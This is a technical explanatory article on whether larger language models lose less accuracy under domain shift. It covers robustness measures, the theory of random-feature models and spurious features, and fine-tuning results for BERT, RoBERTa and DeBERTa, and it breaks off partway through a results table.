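# Model size and robustness to domain shift in language models, and what single training runs can show

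## Domain shift, training recipes and ways to measure robustness

Robustness to domain shift is the degree to which a language model keeps its accuracy on text that differs in kind from the text on which it learned a task. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting words, and its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers commonly release one design in several sizes. The larger models usually score higher on text like the training text, but they cost more to run. It is harder to determine whether they also lose less accuracy on unfamiliar text when nothing else about the training differs.

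The effect of model size on robustness matters to anyone who has to choose a size before seeing results in the target domain. Suppose a company has ten thousand labelled film reviews and wants to classify restaurant reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It can compare a small and a large model on film reviews now, but not on restaurant reviews until someone labels some. The film-review scores will understate the benefit of paying for the large model if it loses less accuracy than the small one on restaurant reviews, and overstate it if it loses more.

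Published studies disagree on whether larger models are more robust to domain shift. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that larger versions of two models of that period did not narrow the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, found smaller drops in larger models. Researchers have mostly trained each size only once for such comparisons, so it is unclear how much of a difference of a few points between two models comes from their size and how much from random variation between training runs.

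### What counts as a domain shift

Calderon and colleagues define a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X (here, texts) and outputs Y (here, labels). Training data come from a source domain S and test data from a target domain T, and a domain shift occurs whenever P_S(X, Y) ≠ P_T(X, Y). This definition is exact, but it doesn't specify where one domain ends and the next begins. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey that sorts generalisation studies by type, states that no precise definition of a domain exists. In practice, the word refers to collections of texts that differ in topic or style.

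Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, used two datasets of film reviews. SST-2 holds short reviews by critics, and IMDb holds full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. They trained models on one dataset to decide whether the reviewer liked the film, then tested them on the same task with the other. For a model trained on SST-2, accuracy on new SST-2 reviews is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on IMDb reviews is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

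Two domains can differ in their texts or in what the texts mean. In a covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes while the probability of a label given a text, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, reviews may get longer and use different vocabulary, but the same sentence still gets the same label. In a label shift, P(Y|X) changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. A model of any size that learned from software reviews will probably get the mascara sentence wrong unless the rest of the text identifies the product. Studies of domain shift commonly assume a covariate shift, though a change of topic can also cause some unnoticed label shift.

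In an adversarial attack, someone edits an input to make a model fail, for instance by inserting a misleading phrase or rewording a question. Small input perturbations, such as typing errors, also alter existing test examples, but no opponent searches for the most damaging edit. A domain shift involves no tampering. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, describe a typical one, in which one set of test questions is about Wikipedia articles and another is about Amazon product reviews.

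Perturbed test sets are easy to make, but results on them may not predict robustness to domain shift. In image recognition, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) ran 204 classifiers through 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to differences between naturally collected datasets. Results on model size deserve the same caution. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested models that find documents relevant to a query. On one dataset, the success rate of attacks fell from 25.1% for the version with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion. The larger version resisted attacks better, but this result does not show how much performance either would lose in a move from encyclopaedia articles to medical ones.

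### Where a shift can enter

Most current language models go through at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words over a very large general corpus. A user then adapts it to a task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples, which changes its parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the new case. Prompting without demonstrations is called zero-shot.

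For a fine-tuned model, the shift is usually between the labelled examples and the test data, as when a model trained on film reviews is tested on restaurant reviews. For a few-shot model, as Calderon and colleagues point out, the shift is between the demonstrations and the test case, and a few film reviews in a prompt specialise a model to films far less than thousands of parameter updates do.

The pretraining corpus can also differ from all the data used later, and this shift is the hardest to identify. A model fine-tuned on film reviews may have no restaurant reviews in its labelled data, but it has very likely seen some in a web-scale pretraining corpus. "Out-of-distribution" therefore only has a meaning relative to a stage of training. Outsiders cannot inspect the pretraining corpus of many large models, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* reserves the label "assumed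 shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it.

### The training seed

The parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples are usually chosen at random. The computer generates these choices from a number called the training seed, so a second run with the same seed, code and hardware should follow nearly the same path. This seed is separate from the one that governs how a finished model samples its answers. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), for example, one seed, 42, determines both the initial parameters and the order of the data, and each combination of model size and data quantity has one run.

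Using one seed for all sizes does not remove chance from the comparison. A larger network has more weights to initialize, so a seed such as 42 gives it a different starting point than a small one, and one starting point may be more favorable than the other. Researchers can at least match the order of the data. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses seed 6198 in every experiment and also copies the exact data order of an earlier model, OLMo-2 1B. This removes one difference between runs but still leaves only one result per configuration.

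*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* distinguishes a model instance, which is a single set of parameters θ*, from a training procedure, which is a probability distribution over such sets, p(θ* | data, hyperparameters, starting model). Each training run draws one θ* from this distribution. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) likewise treats the ten independently trained models it uses at each size as samples from the distribution for that size. Asking whether larger models lose less under domain shift therefore means comparing two distributions, and a study that trains each size once has only one draw from each.

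### What a fixed recipe holds fixed

The training recipe is everything that defines a run apart from model size and seed: the data and their quantity, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), the hyperparameters (settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate), and the stopping rule. To isolate the effect of size, experimenters hold the recipe fixed. This can mean several different experiments, which affect small and large models differently.

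Training models of different sizes on the same amount of data tends to favour the smaller ones. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The smallest model therefore saw about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. By the end, the smallest had presumably learned most of what it could from such text, while the largest still had plenty to gain from more.

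The usual alternative scales the data with the model. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* trains at about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 2.5 billion tokens to a model of 113 million parameters and 7 billion to one of 403 million. This design gives the larger model an advantage, because it trains on nearly three times as much text. If it turns out more robust, the extra text may be the reason.

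Models can also be compared at equal training compute. A common estimate of compute is six operations per parameter per token, so doubling a model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. In the Delphi collection of training runs, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7 billion tokens with 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about one token per parameter. The same compute would train a model of one billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens. A large model trained on as little as one token per parameter may do badly because it has had too little training, which has little to do with domain shift.

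Hyperparameters raise the same difficulty. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, tuned their settings on a model of 1.3 billion parameters and applied them unchanged at four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion. This fixed recipe favours sizes near 1.3 billion if the best settings drift as models grow. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) treats that drift as a quantity to fit, for the learning rate among others. Nezhurina and colleagues warn that a trend across sizes can look steep only because the smallest model was poorly trained. They also show that a published reference point can be weak. EuroLLM-1.7B averages 0.52 on eleven tests, while one of their own models of the same size averages 0.57, although EuroLLM-1.7B was trained with 13 times as much computation.

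Biderman and colleagues lowered the learning rate as model size grew, from 10 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest, but kept the batch size (the amount of text behind each update) at about 2.1 million tokens for all of them. That is four to eight times the usual batch size for models under a billion parameters. They chose consistency over the best result at each size and expected some of their choices to hurt the smaller models, but these performed about as well as other developers' models of the same size. For the Delphi runs, Marin uses a fixed rule instead of fixed values. Part of the rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the token budget and T₀ is a reference budget of 2.5 billion tokens, so each doubling of the data reduces this factor by about a fifth.

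The remaining option is to tune each size separately. Calderon and colleagues did this for every fine-tuned model, choosing the settings that scored best on validation data from the source domain. This avoids training one size with settings chosen for another. But the best settings for film reviews may not be the best for restaurant reviews, and a researcher on a budget can run many more trials with a small model than with a large one.

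Comparisons of off-the-shelf models often hold none of this constant. *MoMaTune* (2026), which adapts models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters to numerical records, notes that the architecture, vocabulary and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) change with size and that each size has only one seed. It does not fit a scaling law to the results.

### Measuring the loss

Here a is ID accuracy and b is OOD accuracy, both as fractions. The simplest measure of robustness is b itself, which may be enough for someone who only wants correct answers on restaurant reviews. But b depends on both the model's ID accuracy and how much accuracy it loses under the shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but most people would hesitate to call it more robust, because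 it lost 14 points and the first lost 5.

Many studies therefore report the drop, a − b, in percentage points. The two measures can also change differently with model size. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of models that operate software tools, accuracy under normal conditions rises with size within every family of models, but for two of the four kinds of disturbance the drops stay mostly flat or grow. A small drop also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. A model that guesses at random in both domains has a drop of about zero, and *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) counts a model that performs very badly on both datasets as robust because it is consistent.

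Three further measures rescale the drop in accuracy. The relative fall, (a − b)/a, divides the drop by the starting accuracy. The ratio of error rates, (1 − b)/(1 − a), is how many times as often the model errs in the new domain as in the original one. The change in log-odds is logit(a) − logit(b), where logit(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x) is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. For example, a small model might fall from 80% to 70% and a large one from 90% to 82%.

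| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | b | 70% | 82% | large |
| Drop | a − b | 10 points | 8 points | large |
| Relative fall | (a − b)/a | 12.5% | 8.9% | large |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − b)/(1 − a) | 1.5 | 1.8 | small |
| Change in log-odds | logit(a) − logit(b) | 0.54 | 0.68 | small |

The small model's errors rise from 20 to 30 per hundred, an increase of 50%. The large model's rise from 10 to 18, which is fewer additional errors but an increase of 80%. The change in log-odds ranks the models the same way as the error ratio because it equals the logarithm of that ratio plus ln(a/b), where a and b are the accuracies before and after the shift. When both accuracies are high, ln(a/b) is small. It contributes 0.13 of the 0.54 for the small model and 0.09 of the 0.68 for the large one. The word "relative" is ambiguous, since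 in this example the loss relative to accuracy is smaller for the large model and the loss relative to error is smaller for the small one.

If two models have the same ID accuracy, all five measures rank them in the same order. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares models with nearly the same ordinary scores, though it tests an input perturbation rather than a domain shift. Ordinary scores on mathematics problems were 44 to 45 across model sizes. When the words were split into unusual tokens, the relative fall was 21.09% for a model of 4 billion parameters and 16.21% for one of 14 billion, so the larger model is more robust on any of the measures. Large and small models seldom have equal ID accuracy, however, and the larger the gap, the more the comparison depends on the choice of measure.

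### Source drop and target drop

All the measures so far compare a model with its own score at home, and a low score away from home has two possible causes. The model may have failed to carry over what it learned, or the new domain may be harder for everybody. To separate them one needs a third number. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, ST the score after training on the source and testing on the target, and TT the score of the same kind of model trained and tested on the target. Then

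SD = SS − ST

TD = TT − ST

SD = TD + (SS − TT)

SD, the source drop, is the same as the ordinary drop. TD, the target drop, is how far the model falls short of one trained on data from the target domain. The last line follows by subtraction, and its bracketed term is the difference in difficulty between the domains for this kind of model.

Calderon and colleagues, who proposed the target drop, explain it with a model that scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on each of two new domains. Its source drop is 15 on both. If a model trained on the first new domain would score 80 there, the target drop is 5. If a model trained on the second would score 70 there, the target drop is −5, meaning the original model does better than one trained on that domain.

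The bracketed term, the difficulty difference, matters when comparing model sizes because it can differ between a small model and a large one. Suppose that in the worked example the small model would reach 74% after training on the target domain and the large one 88%. The small model's source drop of 10 points then consists of a target drop of 4 and a difficulty difference of 6, while the large model's source drop of 8 consists of 6 and 2. The large model therefore has the smaller source drop but the larger target drop. Finding this out requires a labelled training set from the target domain, which the company with the film reviews lacks.

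### Effective robustness

Another way to deal with unequal starting points is to ask what OOD accuracy one would expect from a model with a given ID accuracy, and to count only the surplus. Taori and colleagues call this effective robustness and define it as

ρ = b − β(a),

where β(a) is the OOD accuracy that a baseline predicts for a model with ID accuracy a. They obtain β by fitting a straight line through many ordinary models, with both accuracies on the logit scale. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it does better in the new domain than its home score would lead one to expect.

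This also changes which training differences make a comparison between models unfair. For image classifiers, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that more training data from the same distribution raises accuracy but does not change effective robustness. If language models behave the same way, training a large model on three times as much of the same kind of text would raise its OOD accuracy but not its ρ.

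The conclusion then depends on the fitted line. Suppose the line passes through the example's small model, which scores 80% in-domain and 70% after the shift. If the line's slope on the logit scale is 1, it predicts 84% after the shift for a model with 90% in-domain, and the large model, at 82%, is two points below that. If the slope is 0.8, the prediction is 81.7%, and the large model is slightly above it. The two slopes are close, and the slope of a line fitted to a few models could easily be off by that much.

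Whether the larger of these two models is "more robust" therefore depends on the measure, and the right measure depends on the use. For a firm that wants the most correct answers, the right measure is OOD accuracy, and the large model is better, at 82%. A firm that hired staff to correct errors at the rate it saw on film reviews will have 1.8 times the expected work with the large model and 1.5 times with the small one, even though the large model makes fewer errors in total.

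## What theory predicts about size and shift

Two mathematical results reach opposite but compatible conclusions about whether larger models cope better with shifted data, because they concern different shifts and training objectives. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved that the gap between error on familiar and unfamiliar data narrows as their model grows. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, proved that a large enough model can do worse than chance on rare kinds of examples that a small model handles fairly well.

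### Random features under covariate shift

A random-feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. The model turns an input x with n₀ coordinates into n₁ features, σ(Wx/√n₀), where W is a fixed matrix of random numbers and σ is a nonlinear function. Ridge regression fits the output weights to m training examples by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The overparameterization ratio is n₁/m, the number of features per training example. When this ratio is above 1, the model is overparameterized, meaning it has enough adjustable weights to fit every training example exactly, including noise in the labels.

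Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the training inputs from a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ and the test inputs from one with covariance Σ*. The same linear rule links inputs to labels in both, so this is a covariate shift. Their formulas are exact when n₀, n₁ and m grow to infinity in fixed proportions. Simulations with 512 input coordinates agreed well with the formulas.

Ordinary linear regression shows why such a shift raises the error. Let λᵢ and rᵢ be the variances of the training and test inputs along direction i. The test error is then proportional to the average of rᵢ/λᵢ. If the training inputs hardly vary along a direction, regression estimates its coefficient poorly, which adds more to the test error when the test inputs vary a lot along that direction. Suppose half the directions have a training variance of 2 and the other half 0.5. Without a shift, the average ratio is 1. If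 the test domain swaps the two variances, the average is (0.25 + 4)/2, or about 2.1, so the error more than doubles. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift "hard" when it moves variance towards directions with little training variance without lowering the total.

The expected test error of the random-feature model splits into bias and variance. Both are defined over many repeats of the experiment, each with a new W, new training examples and new label noise. The bias is the squared distance between the average prediction and the correct value, and the variance is the scatter of individual predictions around their average. W corresponds to the training seed here, so differences between seeds contribute to the variance.

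The bias never rises as the model gains features, provided the training and test inputs have the same overall scale. The variance peaks at n₁ = m, where only one setting of the output weights fits all the examples and a little label noise can change that setting drastically. With more features, many settings fit. Training without a penalty then reaches the one with the smallest weights, and the variance falls.

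In the formulas for training without a penalty, the bias stops changing once n₁ exceeds m. From there on, size enters only through the factor s = m/(n₁ − m), which is 1 for a model with twice as many features as examples and 0.1 for one with eleven times as many. The errors before and after the shift are

E_ID = A + Bs

E_OOD = A′ + B′s

where A, B, A′ and B′ don't depend on the number of features. For a hard shift B′ is at least as large as B, so the gap, (A′ − A) + (B′ − B)s, never widens as the model grows. It generally doesn't close either, because A′ − A remains at any size.

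Both errors are linear in s, so each is also linear in the other. Models of every size therefore lie on one straight line, and none has any effective robustness relative to it. The choice of measure matters here too. With the invented values A = 0.1, B = 0.2, A′ = 0.2 and B′ = 0.3, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 narrows the gap between the errors from 0.20 to 0.11 but raises their ratio from 1.7 to 1.9.

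All of the improvement beyond n₁ = m comes from lower variance, and averaging the predictions of several independently trained models also reduces variance. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes from its own analysis that such an ensemble can improve OOD performance about as much as extra parameters do.

The choice of penalty can undo the advantage of size. When Tripuraneni and colleagues set the penalty to the best value for the shifted data, their computed error never rose with size. With the best value for the unshifted data, the error under hard shifts rose over part of the range of sizes before falling again. The company from the previous section has labels only for film reviews, so it would have to tune its models the second way. The problem disappears for extremely large models, because the best penalty no longer depends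 on the shift.

### Spurious features and rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues study a different danger, spurious features, which accompany a label in most of the training data without determining it. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs on artificial backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Label and background together define four groups, and the worst-group error is the highest error rate among them. This error matters for domain shift because waterbirds on land, rare in training, may be common in a new domain. In Sagawa and colleagues' theoretical model, such a change in group proportions also alters P(Y|X), so Tripuraneni and colleagues' result doesn't cover it.

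A common remedy is reweighting. It multiplies each example's loss by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training data, so that every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes with reweighting. On CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, they widened an image network from 1 to 96 units. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%, even though the average error fell. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, and no model that fitted all the training data got below 42.4%.

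They explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize, which can be roughly counted in their simulated data. Of 3,000 training examples, 2,700 belong to majority groups, in which the spurious feature matches the label, and 300 to minority groups, in which it doesn't. The spurious feature has almost no noise. The core feature, which actually reflects the label, is noisier and points the wrong way for about 16% of examples. A large model can still memorize such an example by putting weight on noise specific to it. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize the 300 minority examples, compared with about 480 examples across all groups for a model that relies on the core feature.

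Each memorized example makes the weights larger, and training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Training therefore produces a model that uses the spurious feature and gets new minority examples wrong, because memorized noise does not help classify them. A small model cannot memorize enough examples to do this, so it can reduce the reweighted loss on the minority only by using the core feature. In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%.

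The same count explains why group proportions matter. If the groups were equal in size, relying on the spurious feature would mean memorizing 1,500 examples instead of 300, which is more than relying on the core feature would require. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in their simulation, the large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Increasing model size also stopped raising worst-group error when they made the spurious feature noisier than the core feature.

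Their formal proof uses a linear classifier with N extra noise coordinates, which are useful only for memorization. Let n be the number of training examples and n_min the number in the minority. A classifier that uses the spurious feature but not the core feature can fit the data with a squared weight norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min, while one that uses the core feature but not the spurious feature needs at least a multiple of n. The theorem assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, a much greater imbalance than in the experiments. Under these conditions, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 when N is large and can be below 1/4 when N is zero.

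Reweighting fails in large models because they can classify every training example correctly. Training can push the loss towards zero just by scaling up the parameters, and giving a group a hundred times more weight changes little when its loss is near zero. In the linear case, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same classifier. A small model still makes training errors, and the group weights affect which ones it makes.

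Large models therefore lose the benefit of reweighting, but this does not mean that size harms rare groups in general. Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained without reweighting had high worst-group errors at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds.

Discarding majority examples until all groups were equally large also reversed the effect of size. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted small model, and the two models had nearly the same average error.

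### Ordinary training without group labels

Reweighting and discarding examples both require a group label for every training example, which developers rarely have. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore tested ordinary training, which minimizes average loss and ignores groups. They varied the depth and width of three kinds of image network (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and of BERT, an early transformer language model. Some models were pretrained, and others started from random weights.

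BERT's task was MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence often accompany a contradiction, so the rarest group is pairs whose second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

| Task | Rarest group | Its training examples | Effect of size, pretrained | Effect of size, from scratch |
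|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 | Lower worst-group error | Negligible |
| CelebA, hair colour | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | Negligible | Negligible |
| CelebA, lipstick | Earrings, no lipstick | 4,516 of 162,770 | Negligible | Negligible |
| MultiNLI | Negation word, second sentence follows | 1,483 of 205,357 | Lower worst-group error | Negligible |

On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error "approximately 18.39%" lower than an 18-layer one, which could mean percentage points or a relative reduction. Pham and colleagues reshuffled the training and test data, trained again and reported 95% intervals, so the trends are based on more than one run per size. But they used the same hyperparameters for all sizes in a series, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

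These results agree with Sagawa and colleagues' more than the titles suggest. Both studies found that size had little effect under ordinary training when the features didn't come from a larger pretrained network. The improvement appeared when the pretrained network grew, possibly because larger networks had learned better features before they saw the task. Pham and colleagues left the role of pretraining to later work. Increasing size also didn't make up for the lack of group labels. Pham and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.5% on MultiNLI with ordinary training, while earlier work had reached 77.7% with a method that uses group labels to minimize the worst group's loss.

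Later theory suggests why size makes so little difference when training starts from scratch. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied random-feature models with many more parameters than training examples. They proved that such a model makes nearly the same predictions as linear ridge regression with the penalty

λ̃ = c₁d/n + c₂λd/p

where d is the dimension of the core feature, n the number of examples, p the number of parameters, λ the penalty chosen by the experimenter, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the nonlinear function. The first term remains even if λ is zero, and in their linear model a moderate penalty makes predictions depend on the spurious feature. More parameters shrink only the second term, so widening an already very wide model should change little. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, given enough data, the penalty with the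 lowest ID loss lies in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning on source data therefore doesn't remove this reliance, because the spurious feature is useful there.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) finds that the error on minority groups can peak at different model sizes depending on the ratio of features to examples, and that some differences between groups persist however large the model is.

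### From these models to pretrained transformers

Several assumptions behind these results fail for language models. A random-feature model's hidden features stay fixed, whereas a transformer learns its features, and a larger one may learn different ones. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) analyzes networks of finite width, but its conclusions are still limited to fixed features. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs, a linear rule and squared error, while tests of language models usually count correct answers.

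Language models are overparameterized in some stages of training but not others. In pretraining, even the largest Pythia model was trained on many more tokens than it has parameters, so it was far from being able to fit every token exactly. When a model is underparameterized in this way, the relationship between ID and OOD error is no longer linear, even for random features. Fine-tuning a model with 100 million parameters on ten thousand reviews is much closer to the setting the theory assumes, but it starts from pretrained weights and often stops before the model fits every example.

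A real change of domain can also alter the rule that links texts to labels. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), which applies random-feature models to financial forecasting, argues that this kind of shift deserves at least as much study as covariate shift, and identifies only two earlier articles on random-feature regression out of distribution. Even for pure covariate shift, *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) guarantees good out-of-distribution results for overparameterized linear models only when the target covariance meets certain structural conditions.

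Newer theory deals with transformers directly, though in simplified form. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses a model with L layers that infers a linear rule from examples in its prompt. If all its pretraining data had the same covariance, the OOD loss along a single direction is proportional to

r(1 − r/λ)^(2L)

where λ is again the training variance and r the test variance. Without a shift the loss is zero at any depth, so ID results cannot reveal which depth is more robust. If the test variance is 1.5 times the training variance, the factor (1 − r/λ)^(2L) falls from 0.25 with one layer to 0.004 with four. If it is three times the training variance, the factor rises from 4 to 256. Each layer applies a correction scaled to the training variance, and once the test variance is more than twice as large, every additional layer overshoots further. Depth therefore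 helps under a mild shift and does great damage under a strong one. Pretraining on many different covariances prevents the model from tailoring its corrections to one of them.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for a transformer with linear attention. The largest adversarial change of task that the model tolerates grows with the square root of its capacity, so doubling that change takes four times the capacity. Experiments on 21 pretrained models from five families supported the trend only qualitatively, and very deep models gained less than the theory predicted. The theory concerns worst-case changes to the task, so it may be a poor guide to a shift between film and restaurant reviews.

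*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, states that OOD generalization is possible only if the training and deployment data are related in some specified way. Whether a larger model does better or worse under shift depends on that relation and on the training objective. If restaurant reviews differ from film reviews mainly by varying more in the ways film reviews vary little, the random-feature result favours the larger model. If the film reviews contain a misleading cue and the company reweights its rare groups, a model large enough to fit every review may do worse than a small one. The company cannot tell from film-review accuracy alone which case applies.

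## Fine-tuning experiments that compare model sizes

The most direct way to test whether size helps under domain shift is to fine-tune pretrained models of several sizes on labelled examples from one domain, then test each model on that domain and on others. Experimenters control the labelled data and the shift, but usually not the pretraining, because they start from models that other developers have released.

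Every such comparison involves two gains. Suppose the larger model scores g_ID points more than the smaller one in the source domain and g_OOD points more in the target domain. Then

drop of larger model − drop of smaller model = g_ID − g_OOD

The larger model's performance drops less only if its extra size helps more in the new domain than in the old one. The larger model can also drop more and still perform better than the smaller one in the new domain, as happened repeatedly in an early experiment with BERT.

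### BERT Base and BERT Large

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, with about 110 and 340 million parameters, and several sizes of ALBERT, a variant that uses the same weights in every layer. They followed the standard fine-tuning procedure for BERT and tuned the hyperparameters only lightly. They did not find that larger models narrowed the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, although larger models had done so in image recognition. They reported one score for each combination of model, training data and test data, with no range over repeated runs.

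Besides film reviews, the experiments included a task in which a model rates how similar two sentences are. The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the reference ratings, multiplied by 100. The sentences come from two news sources (Headlines and MSRpar) and two sets of captions (Images and MSRvid). In a third task, models answer questions about articles from CNN or the Daily Mail.

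| Training → test | Base, ID → OOD | Large, ID → OOD | Source drop, Base / Large | Target drop, Base / Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 4.4 / 5.3 | 4.3 / 4.6 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 4.3 / 4.3 | 4.3 / 5.0 |
| Images → MSRvid | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 2.9 / 3.4 |
| MSRvid → Images | 92.4 → 85.8 | 93.9 → 86.8 | 6.6 / 7.1 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
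| Headlines → MSRpar | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 17.1 / 24.7 | 8.9 / 18.0 |
| MSRpar → Headlines | 78.8 → 73.0 | 81.6 → 71.7 | 5.8 / 9.9 | 14.0 / 16.6 |
| CNN → Daily Mail | 53.2 → 46.7 | 67.2 → 59.8 | 6.6 / 7.4 | 1.5 / 1.4 |
| Daily Mail → CNN | 48.2 → 51.8 | 61.2 → 65.5 | −3.6 / −4.3 | 1.4 / 1.7 |

BERT Large had a higher OOD score than BERT Base in six of these eight shifts. In the shift from SST-2 to IMDb, for example, it scored 1.7 points higher on SST-2 and 0.8 points higher on IMDb. Its drop was therefore larger, at 5.3 points compared with 4.4, despite its better IMDb score.

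Hendrycks and colleagues reported only source drops, but each dataset in a pair serves once as source and once as target, so their scores also give the target drops in the last column. These change the interpretation most for the news questions. Both models lost about 7 points going from CNN to the Daily Mail and gained about 4 in the other direction, yet all four target drops lie between 1.4 and 1.7. The CNN questions are easier, as Hendrycks and colleagues suspected, and model size made almost no difference to how well training transferred.

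Averaged over the two directions of a pair, the source drop equals the target drop. BERT Large's average drop exceeds BERT Base's by half a point or less for film reviews, captions and news questions. The difference is substantial only for the two news sources in the similarity task, where BERT Large drops 17.3 points on average and BERT Base drops 11.5. That result depends on two OOD scores, 63.6 and 71.7, and it would take further runs to tell whether they result from the model's size or unlucky training.

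The remaining shifts were mild. Across twelve shifts between reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, the average drop was 0.8 points for BERT Base and 0.9 for BERT Large. DistilBERT, a version of BERT with 66 million parameters, scored about half a point higher on unfamiliar cuisines than on familiar ones.

DistilBERT is small because it was distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate a larger model. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that distillation can reduce robustness, and DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. Most of that loss comes from the Daily Mail test being harder, since DistilBERT's target drop was only 1.9 points.

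Changing the pretraining helped more than changing the model size. RoBERTa Large has roughly as many parameters as BERT Large, but its developers pretrained it on more text, which is one of the largest differences between the two models, though not the only one. RoBERTa Large lost 2.8 points from SST-2 to IMDb, 3.4 from IMDb to SST-2 and 2.9 from MSRpar to Headlines, less than either BERT model in each case. It still lost 15.8 points from Headlines to MSRpar.

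### Smaller drops across seven tasks

Calderon and colleagues covered many more shifts. Each of their seven tasks has five or six domains with equal amounts of training data, and every domain serves as both source and target. They fine-tuned four sizes of DeBERTa (70 to 435 million parameters), three of T5 (60 to 737 million), and two each of RoBERTa and BART. For classification tasks, they tuned hyperparameters separately for each model and source domain, trying three learning rates and four batch sizes.

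Larger models tended to have smaller drops, and this pattern was clearer in classification than in text generation, such as writing summaries or titles. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.

| Task | Model | Parameters | ID | OOD | Average drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | RoBERTa Base | 125M | 95.13 | 91.67 | 3.46 | 19.18 |
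| Sentiment | RoBERTa Large | 355M | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 | 19.82 |
| Inference | RoBERTa Base | 125M | 85.76 | 83.13 | 2.63 | 5.03 |
| Inference | RoBERTa Large | 355M | 89.29 | 87.81 | 1.48 | 2.89 |
| Questions | RoBERTa Base | 125M | 74.01 | 73.15 | 0.86 | 5.03 |
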